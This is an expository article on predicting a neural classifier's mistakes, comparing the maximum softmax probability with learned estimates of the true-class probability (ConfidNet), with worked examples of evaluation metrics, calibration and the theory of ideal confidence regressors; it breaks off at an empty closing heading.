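# Predicting a classifier's mistakes by regressing the probability it gives to the true class

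## Background: scoring a classifier's predictions by how likely they are to be wrong

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to a kind of animal, or a pixel in a street scene to "road" or "pedestrian". Most neural-network classifiers also output a probability for every class. The probability of the chosen class, which users read as a measure of how far to trust the answer, is often misleading because a network can give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. Failure prediction, also known as misclassification detection, is the task of scoring a classifier's predictions so that the wrong ones receive lower scores than the right ones. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed using a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the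 correct class, even when the classifier chose a different one.

With a good score, a system can reject the predictions most likely to be wrong instead of accepting all of them. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), the longer version of the same work, Corbière and colleagues keep a prediction if its score is at least a threshold δ and reject it otherwise. A rejected prediction can go to a person or to a backup system with other sensors, or it can set off an alarm. This is called selective classification, or classification with a reject option. The operator uses held-out labelled data to choose a δ that meets some practical limit. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues give two examples in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022): reject only 20% of cases, or reject until at most 5% of the remaining predictions are errors. Both limits depend only on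 how the score ranks the predictions, so the score doesn't have to be a true probability.

### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2.64, 1.61 and 0, the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The classifier predicts the first class. The probability of that class, 0.70, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP (some papers write MCP or MSR).

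MSP needs no extra computation, and it has been the standard baseline since Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that its value is misleading on its own, because it can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions had an average MSP of 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 66% on the harder CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Random noise given to the digit classifier had an average MSP of 91%.

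Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the problem to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. In the three-class example, adding 1 to the top logit raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.86. Corbière and colleagues give a more basic reason. MSP is by definition the largest of the class probabilities, so it tends to be high whether or not the classifier picked the right class.

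MSP can be high on errors and still be useful for predicting failures if it is even higher on correct predictions, which it mostly is. This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel could report that MSP is a poor measure of confidence but a useful detector of mistakes. However, some errors have an MSP as high as that of many correct predictions, and no threshold on MSP can remove those errors without also rejecting correct predictions.

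### The true-class probability

The true-class probability (TCP) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the second class in the example is correct, TCP is 0.25, while MSP is still 0.70 because it depends only on the classifier's output. If the first class is correct, both are 0.70. TCP therefore equals MSP for every correct prediction and is lower than MSP for every error, unless the correct class ties for the highest probability.

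Computing TCP requires the correct label, which is unknown for a new input. A second network must therefore estimate TCP from the input, and this estimate serves as the confidence score.

### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Four metrics recur in this literature, and a small invented example illustrates them. A classifier makes six predictions, four right and two wrong, and a confidence score ranks them as follows. The last two columns give the result of accepting every prediction down to that row.

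| Score | Prediction | Coverage (share accepted) | Risk (error rate among accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | right | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | right | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 6/6 | 2/6 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. All four correct predictions score above the wrong one at 0.40, but only two score above the wrong one at 0.80, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 75%. Random scores give 50% on average.

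FPR at 95% TPR is measured at a single threshold. Jaeger and colleagues count correct predictions as the positive class, so the metric is the share of errors kept when the threshold is low enough to keep 95% of the correct predictions, and a lower rate is better. With only four correct predictions, that means keeping all of them. The threshold falls to 0.60, one of the two errors is also kept, and the rate is 50%.

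AUPR-Error, which Corbière and colleagues treat as their main metric, is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class. If we flag predictions one by one from the bottom of the table, the first is an error, so precision (the share of flags that are errors) is 100%, with half the errors found. The second error is the fourth prediction we flag, when precision is 2/4. Averaging the two precisions gives an AUPR-Error of 75%. A random score would get roughly the error rate, here 33%.

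That last fact makes AUPR-Error awkward to compare across classifiers. If we replace each correct prediction in the table with ten copies of itself, the error rate drops from 33% to about 5%. The AUROC is still 75%, because the same proportion of pairs is ranked correctly. But twenty correct predictions now separate the two errors, so precision at the second error falls to 2/22 and AUPR-Error falls to 55%. In the baseline results of Hendrycks and Gimpel, MSP has a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 (93% against 87%) but a lower AUPR-Error (43% against 62%). The CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 5% of the test images and the CIFAR-100 classifier on 21%. AUPR-Error is a fair way to compare two scores for one classifier on one test set, but it is not much use for other comparisons.

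AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, comes from selective classification. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. At a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts four of the table's six predictions, one of them wrong, so coverage is 67% and risk is 25%. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better. For this table, the plain average is about 0.19.

Even a perfect ordering of these six predictions would not bring AURC to zero. With both errors ranked last, the average is 0.09, because the errors still count once the system accepts them. A more accurate classifier, with five right answers and its one error ranked last, would get 0.03. Both orderings are perfect, with an AUROC of 100%, but the second classifier has a better AURC because it makes fewer errors.

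Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Some methods for producing a confidence score also change how the classifier trains, and therefore which errors the score has to find. If such a method makes the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, its AUROC can rise, but AURC penalizes the extra errors. This matters when MSP or a second network's estimate of TCP is compared with a method that alters the classifier, but not when the two are compared with each other on the same frozen classifier, since the accuracy is then identical.

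Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC puts excessive weight on the few errors with the highest scores. In a list of six, moving an error from second place to first adds 1/6 to the average risk, while moving it from last place to fifth adds 1/30. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions instead of accepted ones, so every step up the list adds the same amount.

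When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the two metrics gave different top threes on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC because of a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Small differences in AURC should therefore be treated with some caution.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

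Failure prediction is easy to confuse with calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the true frequencies, so that predictions made at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Failure prediction only requires correct predictions to score higher than wrong ones. Scores can meet either goal without meeting the other. Giving all six predictions in the table a score of 0.67 would make them calibrated on average but useless for finding the errors. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 75%, because the order of the predictions wouldn't change.

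The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. Corbière and colleagues write that this does not affect the ranking of the scores, which is exactly true for two classes but only roughly true for three or more, because the effect on MSP depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a prediction with probabilities (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) ranks above one with (0.64, 0.355, 0.005), but a temperature of 2 lowers their MSPs to 0.50 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Still, temperature scaling uses information about which predictions were wrong only to fit a single number, so one would not expect it to identify errors as well as a trained confidence network does.

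Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, regardless of whether the classifier gets it right. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears. The classifier may well answer "ape" when shown a breed of ape that was missing from its training images. An outlier detector should flag this input because it is unfamiliar, but a failure predictor should not, because the answer is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP for both tasks, which is one reason the two literatures overlap so much. For the outlier task, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

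### Earlier second models

Training one model to assess the predictions of another is much older than ConfidNet, with early work in speech recognition. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young defined the confidence of a recognised word as the probability that the word is correct, and fitted a form of regression to predict it from five features. The most informative feature tended to be how often the word appeared in the same position among the recogniser's hundred best transcriptions. They fitted this second model on utterances that had not been used to train the recogniser.

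Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, applied the method to a tool that suggests the next few words to a human translator. Small neural networks used the translation model's own probability and features such as the difficulty of the source sentence to estimate whether a suggestion was correct. With the threshold set to keep 80% of the correct suggestions, the networks raised the share of wrong suggestions rejected from 66% to 77% for a translation model with poor probabilities, but only from 75% to 76% for a stronger model. The gain depended heavily on how bad the original probabilities were, which matters when the baseline is a modern classifier's MSP.

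Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, then studied the question for whole translated sentences and for single words. All of these systems learned from a target of 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, whereas TCP uses a graded target.

The closest earlier work on deep networks is DeVries and Taylor's *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which added a confidence output alongside the classifier's class probabilities and trained the two together. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that the training procedure mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction when the confidence output is low. A penalty on low confidence keeps the network from relying on this help for every example, so training favors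 low confidence only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. DeVries and Taylor mainly aimed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and their confidence score is learned through this trade-off, without a target value. Corbière and colleagues instead leave the trained classifier's predictions unchanged and train a second network to match an explicit target value for each training example.

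## What the true-class probability guarantees when the label is known

Oracle TCP is TCP computed with the real label rather than estimated by a second network. Several of its properties hold for every classifier because the class probabilities add up to 1.

### Two bounds

For a classifier with K classes, Corbière and colleagues prove two bounds, each in about a line:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is correct. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability than the correct class.
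- If TCP is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong. The average of the K probabilities is 1/K, so the largest is at least 1/K, and a class with less than that can't be the one the classifier picked.

With ten classes, a TCP of 0.51 therefore guarantees a correct prediction and a TCP of 0.09 guarantees an error.

In an error, the predicted class has a higher probability than the correct one and the two add up to at most 1, so TCP can be as low as 0 but is always below 1/2. In a correct prediction, TCP equals MSP, which can be anywhere from 1/K to 1. *TCP_α* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding the mistakes of classifiers for Indian classical music, compares these ranges with those of MSP. The table leaves out ties for the highest probability.

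| Score | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Values open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1/K to 1 | 1/K to 1 | the whole range |
| TCP | 0 to just under 1/2 | 1/K to 1 | 1/K to just under 1/2 |

A prediction can be wrong with an MSP of 0.99, but not with a TCP of 0.51. Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to detect with MSP, but the higher the confidence in the wrong class, the lower the maximum possible TCP. If the classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.95, the correct class can have at most 0.05.

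### The overlap band

Between 1/K and 1/2, TCP alone doesn't settle whether a prediction is right. The size of this overlap band depends on the number of classes:

| Classes | Overlap band |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 only |
| 3 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

With two classes, the band is a single point, which a prediction can reach only through an exact tie, so oracle TCP separates errors from correct predictions perfectly. The band widens as the number of classes K grows. Singh and colleagues object that this makes the guarantee weakest for classifiers with many classes, where they think confidence estimates are needed most. But most of the widening happens early, since the width is 1/2 − 1/K, which is already 0.4 for ten classes and always stays below 0.5. Beyond about ten classes, the number of predictions that fall inside the band matters much more than any further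 widening.

A correct prediction and a wrong one can have the same true-class probability (TCP). For example, if a ten-class classifier gives 0.30 to the correct class and about 0.08 to each of the other nine, its prediction is correct. If it gives 0.30 to the correct class, 0.60 to a wrong one and splits the remaining 0.10 among the other eight, its prediction is wrong. TCP is 0.30 in both cases, so no threshold on TCP can separate the two predictions.

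MSP does worse than TCP on this pair. TCP ties the two predictions, but MSP ranks the wrong one higher, at 0.60 against 0.30. TCP can also get the order wrong. If the wrong prediction had 0.45 on the true class and 0.50 on the predicted class, its TCP would be 0.45, higher than the correct prediction's 0.30. MSP would also rank that pair wrongly, at 0.50 against 0.30.

Oracle TCP differs from MSP only in scoring errors lower, so any pair that MSP ranks correctly stays correctly ranked, and some of the other pairs may be corrected. Oracle TCP therefore can't do worse than MSP on AUROC, AUPR-Error, FPR at 95% TPR or AURC, whatever the classifier and however many classes it has. For failure prediction, this guarantee is arguably more useful than the two bounds, since it concerns the ranking directly and covers predictions inside the band.

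### How many predictions fall in the band

Corbière and colleagues report that the overlap is extremely small in practice and illustrate this with the CIFAR-10 test predictions. In the longer version of the work, they give counts for SVHN, a ten-class dataset of photographed house-number digits. The classifier, a small convolutional network, makes 1,186 errors on 26,032 test images.

| Score | Errors below 0.1 | Errors from 0.1 to 0.5 | Errors above 0.5 | Correct from 0.1 to 0.5 | Correct above 0.5 |
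|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | 329 | 857 | 206 | 24,640 |
| Oracle TCP | 500 | 686 | 0 | 206 | 24,640 |

Under MSP, 72% of the errors score above 0.5, as do nearly all the correct predictions. Under oracle TCP, no errors score above 0.5. The band still contains 58% of the errors, but the overlap is small because fewer than 1% of the correct predictions fall in the band.

Singh and colleagues are right that no threshold on TCP completely separates errors from correct predictions, but on SVHN a threshold of 0.5 on oracle TCP would reject all 1,186 errors and only 206 of the 24,846 correct predictions. The same threshold on MSP would reject the same 206 correct predictions but only 329 errors. Across all thresholds, oracle TCP has an AUROC of 99.95%, compared with 93.20% for MSP.

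The pattern is similar on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which a network labels every pixel with one of 11 classes. About 29% of the wrongly labelled pixels fall in the band, compared with 0.5% of the correctly labelled ones.

Corbière and colleagues offer overconfidence as one possible explanation for why so few correct predictions fall in the band. A correct prediction falls there only if its MSP is at most 1/2, and an overconfident network gives nearly every prediction a high MSP. Overconfidence also lowers the TCP of errors, because a high probability on the wrong class leaves little for the true one. The overconfidence that makes MSP misleading would then make oracle TCP separate correct predictions from errors more cleanly.

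This can't be the whole explanation, because the SVHN classifier is hardly overconfident by the paper's own measurements. Its expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is only 0.5 percentage points. High accuracy is enough to keep the overlap small. If a classifier is calibrated, at least half of its predictions with an MSP below 1/2 are wrong, so the correct predictions in the band can't outnumber the errors. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, these correct predictions make up at most 5% of the test set.

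Overconfidence probably matters more on CIFAR-100, where the classifier is right on only 66% of the test images and has a calibration error of 22 points. By the same argument, if a classifier with that accuracy were calibrated, correct predictions in the band could make up as much as a third of the test set. Oracle TCP should therefore look less impressive for a classifier that is both inaccurate and well calibrated.

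### The link to log loss

TCP is also a familiar quantity in another form. Classifiers usually train by minimizing cross-entropy, or log loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It follows that

TCP = exp(−loss)

A TCP of 1/2 corresponds to a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a TCP of 1/K to a loss of ln K, which is about 2.30 for ten classes. The prediction must therefore be correct when the loss is below ln 2 and wrong when it is above ln K. A network that estimates TCP for a new input is in effect estimating the classifier's loss on that input, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean lower loss.

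The change of scale affects a second network trained with squared error. Two misclassified inputs with TCPs of 0.01 and 0.0001 have losses of 4.6 and 9.2, and if the network regressed the loss, much of its training would go toward fitting differences like this one. Their TCPs are almost the same, which suits failure prediction because both are clearly errors and there is little reason to distinguish them.

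Corbière and colleagues cite this link to note that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. TCP doesn't have this property. Suppose the first of two classes is correct 70% of the time. A classifier that always gives it 0.7 has an average TCP of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always gives it 1 has an average of 0.70. Average TCP therefore rewards overconfidence. This doesn't harm ConfidNet, which doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, but it would make TCP a poor objective for training the classifier.

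### Dividing by the top probability

Corbière and colleagues also define a second target that removes the overlap band by dividing TCP by MSP:

ratio target = TCP / MSP

For any number of classes, the ratio is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every error. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for TCP. In the invented ten-class pair, both predictions had a TCP of 0.30, but the correct one has a ratio of 1 and the wrong one has a ratio of 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

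The ratio of the true-class probability to the predicted-class probability is exp(z_true − z_predicted), where z is a class's logit, because the softmax denominator cancels. The ratio therefore depends only on how far the true class's logit is below the predicted class's.

The ratio's weakness is that it barely separates some errors from correct predictions. An error with 0.49 on the correct class and 0.50 on the predicted class gets a ratio of 0.98, while every correct prediction gets 1. Singh and colleagues point out that the ratio approaches 1 as the two probabilities approach each other, so the ranges of the two groups touch even though they don't overlap. A second network would have to estimate the ratio to within 0.02 to tell this error from a correct prediction. Under plain TCP, the same error has a target of 0.49, far from the 0.99 of a confident correct prediction.

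Corbière and colleagues expected the ratio to be harder to learn because all correct predictions have to match a single value. A correct prediction made with probability 0.51 has a target of 1, as does one made with probability 0.99, so the ratio discards the difference between them. Singh and colleagues propose a modified ratio that keeps a fixed gap between the targets for errors and 1.

### Reading the oracle histogram

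The best-known illustration of the case for TCP is a pair of histograms of CIFAR-10 test predictions, one plotted by MSP and the other by oracle TCP. Correct and wrong predictions overlap considerably in the MSP histogram, but in the TCP histogram the errors shift towards 0 while the correct predictions stay near 1. The doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) shows the pair for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and includes similar histograms for the other datasets.

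The histograms use relative density, which scales each group by its own size. This makes the errors visible, although they are only about 8% of predictions on CIFAR-10, but it also makes the overlap look smaller than it is in absolute numbers. On SVHN, fewer than 1% of the correct predictions are in the band, so they would barely show on such a plot, yet they make up 206 of the 892 predictions in the band, or nearly a quarter.

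A bigger problem is that oracle TCP is computed from the label. By construction, no error can have a TCP above 1/2, for any classifier on any dataset. Consider a set of images with labels drawn at random from ten classes, and a classifier that always gives 0.991 to one class and 0.001 to each of the others. It is right about one time in ten. Oracle TCP is 0.991 whenever it is right and 0.001 whenever it is wrong, so the histogram shows perfect separation. But a second network could not predict from a new image whether the classifier's guess will be right.

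The histogram also gives little reason to prefer TCP over other training targets. Once the label is known, the plain correctness target (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for an error) separates correct predictions from errors perfectly, and so does the ratio. TCP separates them less well than either, so any advantage it has must come from what a network can learn from it.

On SVHN, a trained network scored far below the oracle. With the same classifier and test images, MSP has an AUPR-Error of 48.2% and oracle TCP has 98.9%. ConfidNet, the trained network, reached 50.7% in the 2019 experiments.

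## What a network can learn when the label is hidden

A confidence network falls short of oracle TCP because it receives only the input. At best, it can learn the average TCP of inputs it cannot distinguish, and this average can rank predictions very differently from oracle TCP.

### The best possible estimate

Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet using the squared difference between its output and TCP as the loss for each training example. The derivation here of what such a network ideally learns is elementary and independent of their papers.

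Suppose that 70% of the blurred digits that look a certain way are sevens and 30% are ones. The classifier gives all of them a probability of 0.8 for seven and 0.2 for one. TCP is then 0.8 for the sevens and 0.2 for the ones, but the confidence network can't tell them apart and must give them all the same output c. Its average squared error is

0.7 × (c − 0.8)² + 0.3 × (c − 0.2)²

The c that minimizes this is the mean of the targets, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

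In general, let p_k be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Let q_k be the true frequency of class k among the inputs that the confidence network can't distinguish from the one in front of it. The ideal regressor, meaning the one with the lowest possible squared error, outputs

t = Σ_k q_k p_k

The true frequencies depend on the information available to the network. If it could tell the blurred sevens from the ones, q would be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and t would equal oracle TCP. But such a network could identify the digits itself, so it could replace the classifier. Oracle TCP's near-perfect ranking is therefore a realistic goal for a confidence network only if that network is far better than the classifier at recognizing digits.

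The formula also assumes that the training examples resemble the inputs the network will receive later. ConfidNet normally trains on the same images as the classifier, which tends to be right more often on those images than on new ones, so the average TCP that ConfidNet learns is likely to be too high. This doesn't affect the ranking if all scores are too high by the same amount, but that isn't guaranteed.

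### A calibrated classifier leaves nothing to gain

Suppose that the classifier is calibrated in a strong sense, with probabilities that match the true frequencies for every input the confidence network can distinguish. Then q_k = p_k, and the ideal regressor outputs the sum of the squared probabilities:

t = Σ_k p_k²

With two classes and an MSP of p, the ideal regressor predicts p² + (1 − p)². This value rises steadily with p, from 0.50 at an MSP of 0.5 to 0.58 at 0.7 and 0.82 at 0.9, so the regressor ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. Oracle TCP separates errors from correct predictions perfectly in any two-class problem, but the best estimate of it adds nothing to MSP here. Among predictions with an MSP of 0.7, 30% are wrong, and the information available to the network doesn't show which ones.

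With three or more classes, the ideal regressor can do worse than MSP. Suppose input A has probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and input B has (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). The classifier is wrong on inputs like A 50% of the time and on inputs like B 45% of the time, so B should score higher. MSP ranks them correctly, but the ideal regressor outputs the sum of squares, which is 0.490 for A and 0.404 for B. A's large second probability raises its score, because when the classifier is wrong on inputs like A, the correct class usually has a probability of 0.49.

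With more classes, the sum of squares can misrank predictions more badly. If a ten-class classifier gives 0.55 to one class and 0.05 to each of the others, the sum is 0.325. If it splits its probability evenly among three classes, the sum is higher, at 0.333, even though it will be wrong two times out of three. Confident predictions are much less affected. With ten classes, a prediction with a lower MSP can have a higher sum than one with an MSP of 0.90 only if its own MSP is above 0.894.

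No score, including a network's estimate of TCP, can beat MSP in any of these cases, because for a classifier calibrated in this sense MSP is exactly the probability that the prediction is right.

### Scores computed from the probabilities alone

The sum of squares can also be computed without a second network. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) used it to score the predictions of already trained classifiers. They proved that if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and the sum is s, the chance of an error lies between 1 − √s and 1 − s. This range is 0.30 to 0.51 for input A and 0.36 to 0.60 for input B. The ranges overlap, so the sum can put A and B in the wrong order. When the probabilities are not exactly right, the range widens.

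On image datasets the sum of squares ranked errors almost exactly as well as MSP. With no access to anything but the softmax output, Granese and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Sum of squares | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SVHN | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9% | 84.9% |

They report larger gains on three text datasets, for example 89.7% against 87.4% on Amazon fashion reviews. The squares probably don't explain this, because a variant of DOCTOR that uses only MSP also got 89.7%. That variant ranks predictions in the same order as MSP, so its AUROC should have equalled MSP's. The difference probably comes from the choice of thresholds in the experiments.

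Entropy, another common score, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so high entropy means low confidence. Corbière and colleagues criticize it in their comparison with Monte Carlo Dropout, a method that runs the classifier several times with randomly disabled units and averages the softmax outputs. They point out that if the first class is the true one, a prediction with probabilities (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) is correct and one with (0.34, 0.65, 0.01) is wrong, yet both have the same entropy.

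This argument against entropy applies equally to MSP, which is 0.65 for both predictions, and to any other score that depends only on the sorted probabilities, such as the sum of squares. Oracle TCP does separate the two predictions, at 0.65 and 0.34, but only because it uses the label. ConfidNet could separate them only if it had learned something else that distinguishes the inputs, for instance that the classifier is wrong more often when it predicts the second class. The 2019 paper made the same argument with two classes, where it is even weaker as a case against entropy in particular, because entropy and MSP always give the same ranking when there are only two classes.

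Corbière and colleagues also show two SVHN images, one misclassified and one classified correctly, for which Monte Carlo Dropout gives nearly the same entropy, about 0.79. ConfidNet gives the error 0.45 and the correct prediction 0.89, but MSP also ranks them correctly, at 0.60 and 0.82. The pair therefore illustrates a weakness of entropy but is no reason to prefer ConfidNet's ranking to MSP's.

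Entropy has a weakness that MSP lacks. Entropy is 0.74 for input A and 1.00 for input B, so it ranks A as the safer prediction, as the sum of squares does.

### Where a gain over MSP can come from

A confidence network can beat MSP only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way the network can detect. Suppose the classifier gives inputs C and D the same probabilities, (0.9, 0.1). The true class frequencies are (0.9, 0.1) for inputs like C, but (0.5, 0.5) for inputs like D. MSP gives both inputs a score of 0.9. The ideal regressor gives C a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and D a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, so it correctly ranks D lower.

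The softmax output is identical for C and D, so the network needs other information to tell them apart. It could use the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, as ConfidNet does. Many different feature vectors lead to the same probabilities. For example, logits of (2.2, 0) and (12.2, 10) both give about (0.9, 0.1), because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, might indicate how familiar the input is. The network could also use a second encoder that works from the image and can pick up details the classifier's encoder ignored. Whether either source contains useful information about errors has to be tested, and the result can differ between classifiers.

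The full softmax output contains some useful information that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) leaves out, including which class was predicted. If predictions of "cat" at 0.8 are right 60% of the time and predictions of "truck" at 0.8 are right 95% of the time, a second network can learn to give the "cat" predictions a lower score, using only the softmax output as input.

*DOCTOR* also reports a gain from using information outside the softmax output. Granese and colleagues used the classifier's gradients to make a tiny change to each image before scoring it. The AUROC of the sum of squares rose from 94.0% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.0% to 88.2% on CIFAR-100. Changing the image adds information about how the classifier responds to nearby inputs, which isn't in its output for the original image. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since they chose settings that gave good results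 on these datasets.

Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve their ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic data and image benchmarks in which the ranking improved only with adjustments that could reorder the scores or that used the classifier's features.

A network can improve on MSP even when the classifier is calibrated in the usual sense, because calibration holds only on average. For example, suppose a classifier gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) to equal numbers of two kinds of input, and is always right on one kind and right 80% of the time on the other. Its overall accuracy on these inputs is 90%, so it is calibrated. A network that can tell the two kinds apart would ideally score them at 0.90 and 0.74, while MSP scores both at 0.90.

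*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for two-class problems. It compares a second model's estimate of the classifier's loss with the classifier's own estimate, which is the expected loss if its probabilities are right. The second model can do better only by finding groups of inputs on which the classifier is miscalibrated, and any large enough miscalibration of the relevant kind makes a better estimate possible. The main theorem covers losses that are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct, which excludes TCP, but the same reasoning works for TCP with two classes. TCP minus the sum of squares equals (2p − 1)(C − p), where p is MSP and C is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. On average this differs from zero only where the chance of being right differs from p. In tests on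 two banking datasets, second models gained the most over poorly calibrated classifiers such as naive Bayes, and almost nothing over logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks. A second model that does better also shows how to improve the classifier. Gollakota and colleagues expect second models to be most useful when they have information that the classifier lacked, such as a patient's medical history alongside an X-ray.

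A better classifier should therefore leave less for a confidence network to add. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that as the classifier's probabilities get closer to the true ones, MSP tends to get closer to the true chance of being right, and its ranking improves.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which one classifier passes difficult inputs on to another in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* Maximum softmax probability (MSP) often worked well for deciding which inputs to pass on, but learned rules did significantly better under label noise or distribution shift. Either condition can make MSP a poor guide to the true chance of an error. A second network can correct for this only if its training data reflect the problem.

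### Comparison with the correctness target

A network could instead learn the correctness target, which is one when the classifier is right and zero when it is wrong. By the same derivation, the network's ideal output is the average of this target, which is the probability that the classifier is right. No other score based on the same information can rank errors better.

The reason comes from Chow's rule (1970), which is to reject a prediction when its expected cost is higher than the cost of rejecting it. If all errors cost the same, the rule rejects predictions whose probability of error is above some threshold. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) proved that the best rule has the same form when the goal is to accept as many predictions as possible without exceeding a given error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc,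 Prusa and Voracek, 2021) added the case where the system must accept a given share of inputs with as few errors as possible. If the system accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance, swapping them lowers the expected error rate without changing how many inputs are accepted. Ranking inputs by their probability of error is therefore best at every coverage, and it also gives the lowest expected AURC.

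The result holds for any fixed classifier, however bad its probabilities are. Franc and colleagues also prove that squared-error regression on the classifier's loss recovers the right ranking in the limit. When all errors have the same loss, this is regression on the correctness target with the scale reversed.

The table compares what MSP and the two ideal regressors give to inputs A to D and to two further inputs, E and F.

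| Input | Classifier's probabilities | True frequencies | MSP | Ideal for TCP | Ideal for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | the same | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | the same | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.90, 0.10 | the same | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
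| F | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The classifier is overconfident on E, where it is right only 60% of the time, and underconfident on F, where it is right 90% of the time. MSP scores E far higher than F, and the ideal TCP regressor still scores E slightly higher. The TCP target includes the classifier's own probabilities, whereas the correctness target depends only on whether the prediction was right. Even a perfect estimate of TCP therefore reflects some of the classifier's overconfidence and underconfidence.

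With unlimited data and an ideal network, TCP therefore can't beat the correctness target and will sometimes do worse. But Corbière and colleagues found that TCP did better in practice, for instance with an AUPR-Error of 49.9% against 48.0% on CIFAR-10. This advantage must come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal.

Limited data is the most obvious possible reason that TCP helps. Granese and colleagues argue that a good classifier makes too few errors to train a second model on, and that the probability of error can't in general be learned from training samples. This is compatible with the proof by Franc and colleagues, which applies as the number of examples grows without limit. But Franc and colleagues note that their guarantee also requires a family of scores that includes the right one, and training that finds the best member of that family. Their experiments used large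 datasets and simple linear scores to keep the effects of limited data and imperfect training small. TCP still had a lower AURC than the correctness target on ten of eleven datasets, though the difference in average rank was just short of significant. TCP may therefore also help when the second model is too simple to represent the probability of being right.

### The soft-label explanation

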